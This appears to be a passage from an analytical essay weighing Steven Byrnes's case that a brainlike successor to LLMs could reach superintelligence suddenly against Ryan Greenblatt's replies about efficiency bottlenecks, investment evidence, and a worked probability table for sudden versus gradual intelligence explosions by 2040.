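Byrnes expects the new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years or less. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he also estimates the research effort involved. He thinks that once the paradigm does anything impressive that LLMs cannot do, only about 0 to 30 person-years of work will separate it from superintelligence. The *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes that LLMs continue to improve, requires millions of person-years to cross the same gap.

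His first reason is that there seems to be a fairly simple core of intelligence, which LLMs lack. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same general learning method. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design. Once researchers understand the method, he argues, they will not need to build each ability separately, because the system will learn them.

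The second reason is that a brainlike system would have to work up to human understanding by itself, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. LLMs became useful early because they copied human writing, which gave them many human abilities at once. A brainlike system's early stages would be slow and unimpressive, but nothing special would stop it at the human level. Byrnes mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created although nobody had taught them a grammatical language. An LLM that had never seen grammatical language would not invent one.

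LLMs make the change look more sudden because a half-finished successor will attract little money or attention if it can do only what LLMs already do better. Byrnes compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming, which has a few niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters but which most of the field ignores.

His third reason is spare computing power. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and Byrnes guesses that a brainlike system will match humans after a thousandth as many. If he is right, a company able to use 10^26 operations on one training run could train 5,000 such systems, or one with 5,000 times as much computing. The data centres built for LLMs would already exist, as would about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which Byrnes expects to become much more useful once people understand the main idea.

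He challenges anyone who expects a slower transition to name the bottleneck. That bottleneck would have to let the new paradigm do impressive things but still keep it from reaching superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work.

How soon and how suddenly a different kind of AI would arrive depends almost entirely on whether intelligence has a simple core. The brain shows that there is a learning method better than today's in at least some respects, but not that people will find the whole method at once. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits, and the exceptions he lists include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

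In 2025 he also compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, and Lean's community certified it as correct. This supports the view behind the 2025 comparison, that a discovery can be possible for a long time and then arrive quickly. But it weakens the claim that LLMs will be only ordinary tools in the search for the next paradigm, although a proof is much easier to check than a new theory of learning.

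### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt answers the challenge in *Foom & Doom 1* by arguing that efficiency will be the bottleneck. Early versions of a new technology are usually poor. The first brainlike system to match human experts might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain, and closing that gap would take much more research. He expects someone with a huge cluster of computers to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. He also points out that the core of an LLM is simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, but researchers needed years to get from there to today's models.

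Another commenter supported him by arguing that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's method must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. There might be 20 of these parts, each hard to discover, and AI with only some of them might be very expensive or no more capable than an unskilled worker. A third person replied that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. Byrnes replied that partial versions would exist but would do nothing LLMs could not, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly finished.

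Greenblatt also expects developers to combine any new method with LLMs, or at least to train it on human data. It would then become useful earlier and at a lower level of ability, and the transition would be smoother. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a system that learns by imitation starts repeating an unfamiliar remark, while a person would ask what it means. His view seems too confident. His reasons for thinking that a brainlike system doesn't need imitation are not reasons to think that every mixture would be useless, and companies with large LLMs would certainly try one.

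The two also disagree about Go. Greenblatt notes that programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Yudkowsky, in the debate described earlier, emphasised that they went from far below professionals to far above them in about two years. These claims can both be right, because the human range includes amateurs, and programs played at amateur level for a long time. Byrnes compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that this comparison implies something quite different from Byrnes's scenario. LLMs would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast amounts of computing.

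He calculates that a Go program would need about 30 to 300 times as much computing to improve from skilled human level to far above the best human. OpenAI's spending on computing recently grew about 3.7-fold a year. If a new paradigm at first needed all the computing a leading company could afford to match skilled humans, a further 30- to 300-fold increase at that pace would take roughly two and a half to four and a half years. If it needed only a few chips, as Byrnes expects, the company could provide the increase immediately. The amount of computing the first impressive version needs therefore matters more than whether the brain's method is simple.

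Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the extreme version, in which a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He thought a milder surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress, was about 10% likely before AI fully automates AI research and about 20% likely before AI becomes wildly superhuman.

### What heavy investment shows

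Greenblatt thinks the evidence so far favours a gradual takeoff by about 2 to 1. People who expected a gradual takeoff correctly predicted that companies would invest enormous sums as AI became more useful. People who expected a sudden one made almost no prediction about this. At that ratio, someone who had given a sudden takeoff an 80% chance should have lowered it to 67%, and someone who had given it 50% should have lowered it to 33%.

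However, the investment went mainly into LLMs. It is good evidence that an LLM takeoff would be gradual, because LLMs became commercially valuable long before they could automate AI research. But it is weaker evidence about a successor. If LLMs fell short and a little-known method replaced them, the money spent on LLMs would be almost no evidence of how much warning the new method would give. For anyone who accepts the factor of 2, a smaller one therefore makes sense for what happens after an LLM shortfall.

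Another participant in the discussion, replying to Greenblatt, tentatively expected a new paradigm to bring a somewhat faster takeoff than LLMs would. This person still thought memory and continual learning would be poor at first and improve gradually, but that their usefulness could jump. A reader of Astral Codex Ten illustrates how this might happen with an AI worker that learns on the job but needs 100 times as many examples as a person. No employer would want it, because someone would have to show it a simple task 500 to 1,000 times. Its learning could improve steadily for years without affecting the economy, then quickly become valuable once it needed only a few examples.

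### Later but more sudden

If LLMs are likely to produce a gradual explosion and other methods are more likely to produce a sudden one, closing the LLM route changes both the probability of an explosion and its probable speed. Let "sudden" mean that AI goes from being unable to do most AI research to being superintelligent in less than a year. Take the forecaster with P(H) = 0.5 and P(L given H) = 0.6, and suppose they think an explosion would be sudden with probability 0.1 through LLMs and 0.4 through any other route. If the LLM route closes and they learn nothing else, their forecast for 2040 changes like this:

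| Outcome by 2040 | Before | After the LLM route closes |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden explosion | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gradual explosion | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| No explosion | 0.50 | 0.71 |

If LLMs fail, an explosion becomes much less likely, but almost all of the reduction is in gradual explosions. The share of explosions that would be sudden rises from 22% to 40%. Someone who worries mainly about having no time to react might therefore have no reason to worry less.

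Delay could also speed up any explosion directly, because more computing would be available when it began. By the commenter's estimate above, the price of computing falls to about 15% of its present level in five years, so the same budget would buy nearly seven times as much. In the growth equation, with λ at 0.6, AI research would then start about three times as fast. The extra computing would not change r, so it would not make the loop claim more likely to be true.

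This effect requires companies to keep buying chips, or at least to keep the ones they have. If LLMs fell short and caused another AI winter, manufacturers might build fewer chips and owners might sell or scrap old ones. The successor would also have to run well on hardware designed for LLMs.

The larger shift, from 22% to 40%, depends on the successor being quite unlike LLMs. One of Byrnes's readers, who had worked on models of the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what transformers do and that LLMs lack counterparts of other brain regions. If so, the successor might be an LLM with additions, and many of its abilities would already have arrived gradually. The forecaster's figures of 0.1 and 0.4 would then be much closer together. If both were 0.1, ruling out the LLM route would lower the probability of a sudden explosion by 2040 from 0.05 to 0.03.

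A sudden takeoff by a different kind of AI would not necessarily confirm the claim about recursive self-improvement. Byrnes expects people to do most of the 0 to 30 person-years of work, so AI could become superintelligent before recursive self-improvement had contributed much. Someone who counts only intelligence explosions driven by AI doing the research should give the sudden case a lower probability than someone who counts any fast takeoff.

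The disagreement about suddenness also affects how to interpret the lack of an obvious successor in 2026. If Greenblatt is right that weaker versions come first, an approach that will transform AI within three years should probably be visible by now, so not seeing one makes an early arrival less likely. If Byrnes is right, the approach would look like an obscure research topic until shortly before it succeeded, so we would expect roughly the same lack of impressive results whether the successor is two years away or twenty.
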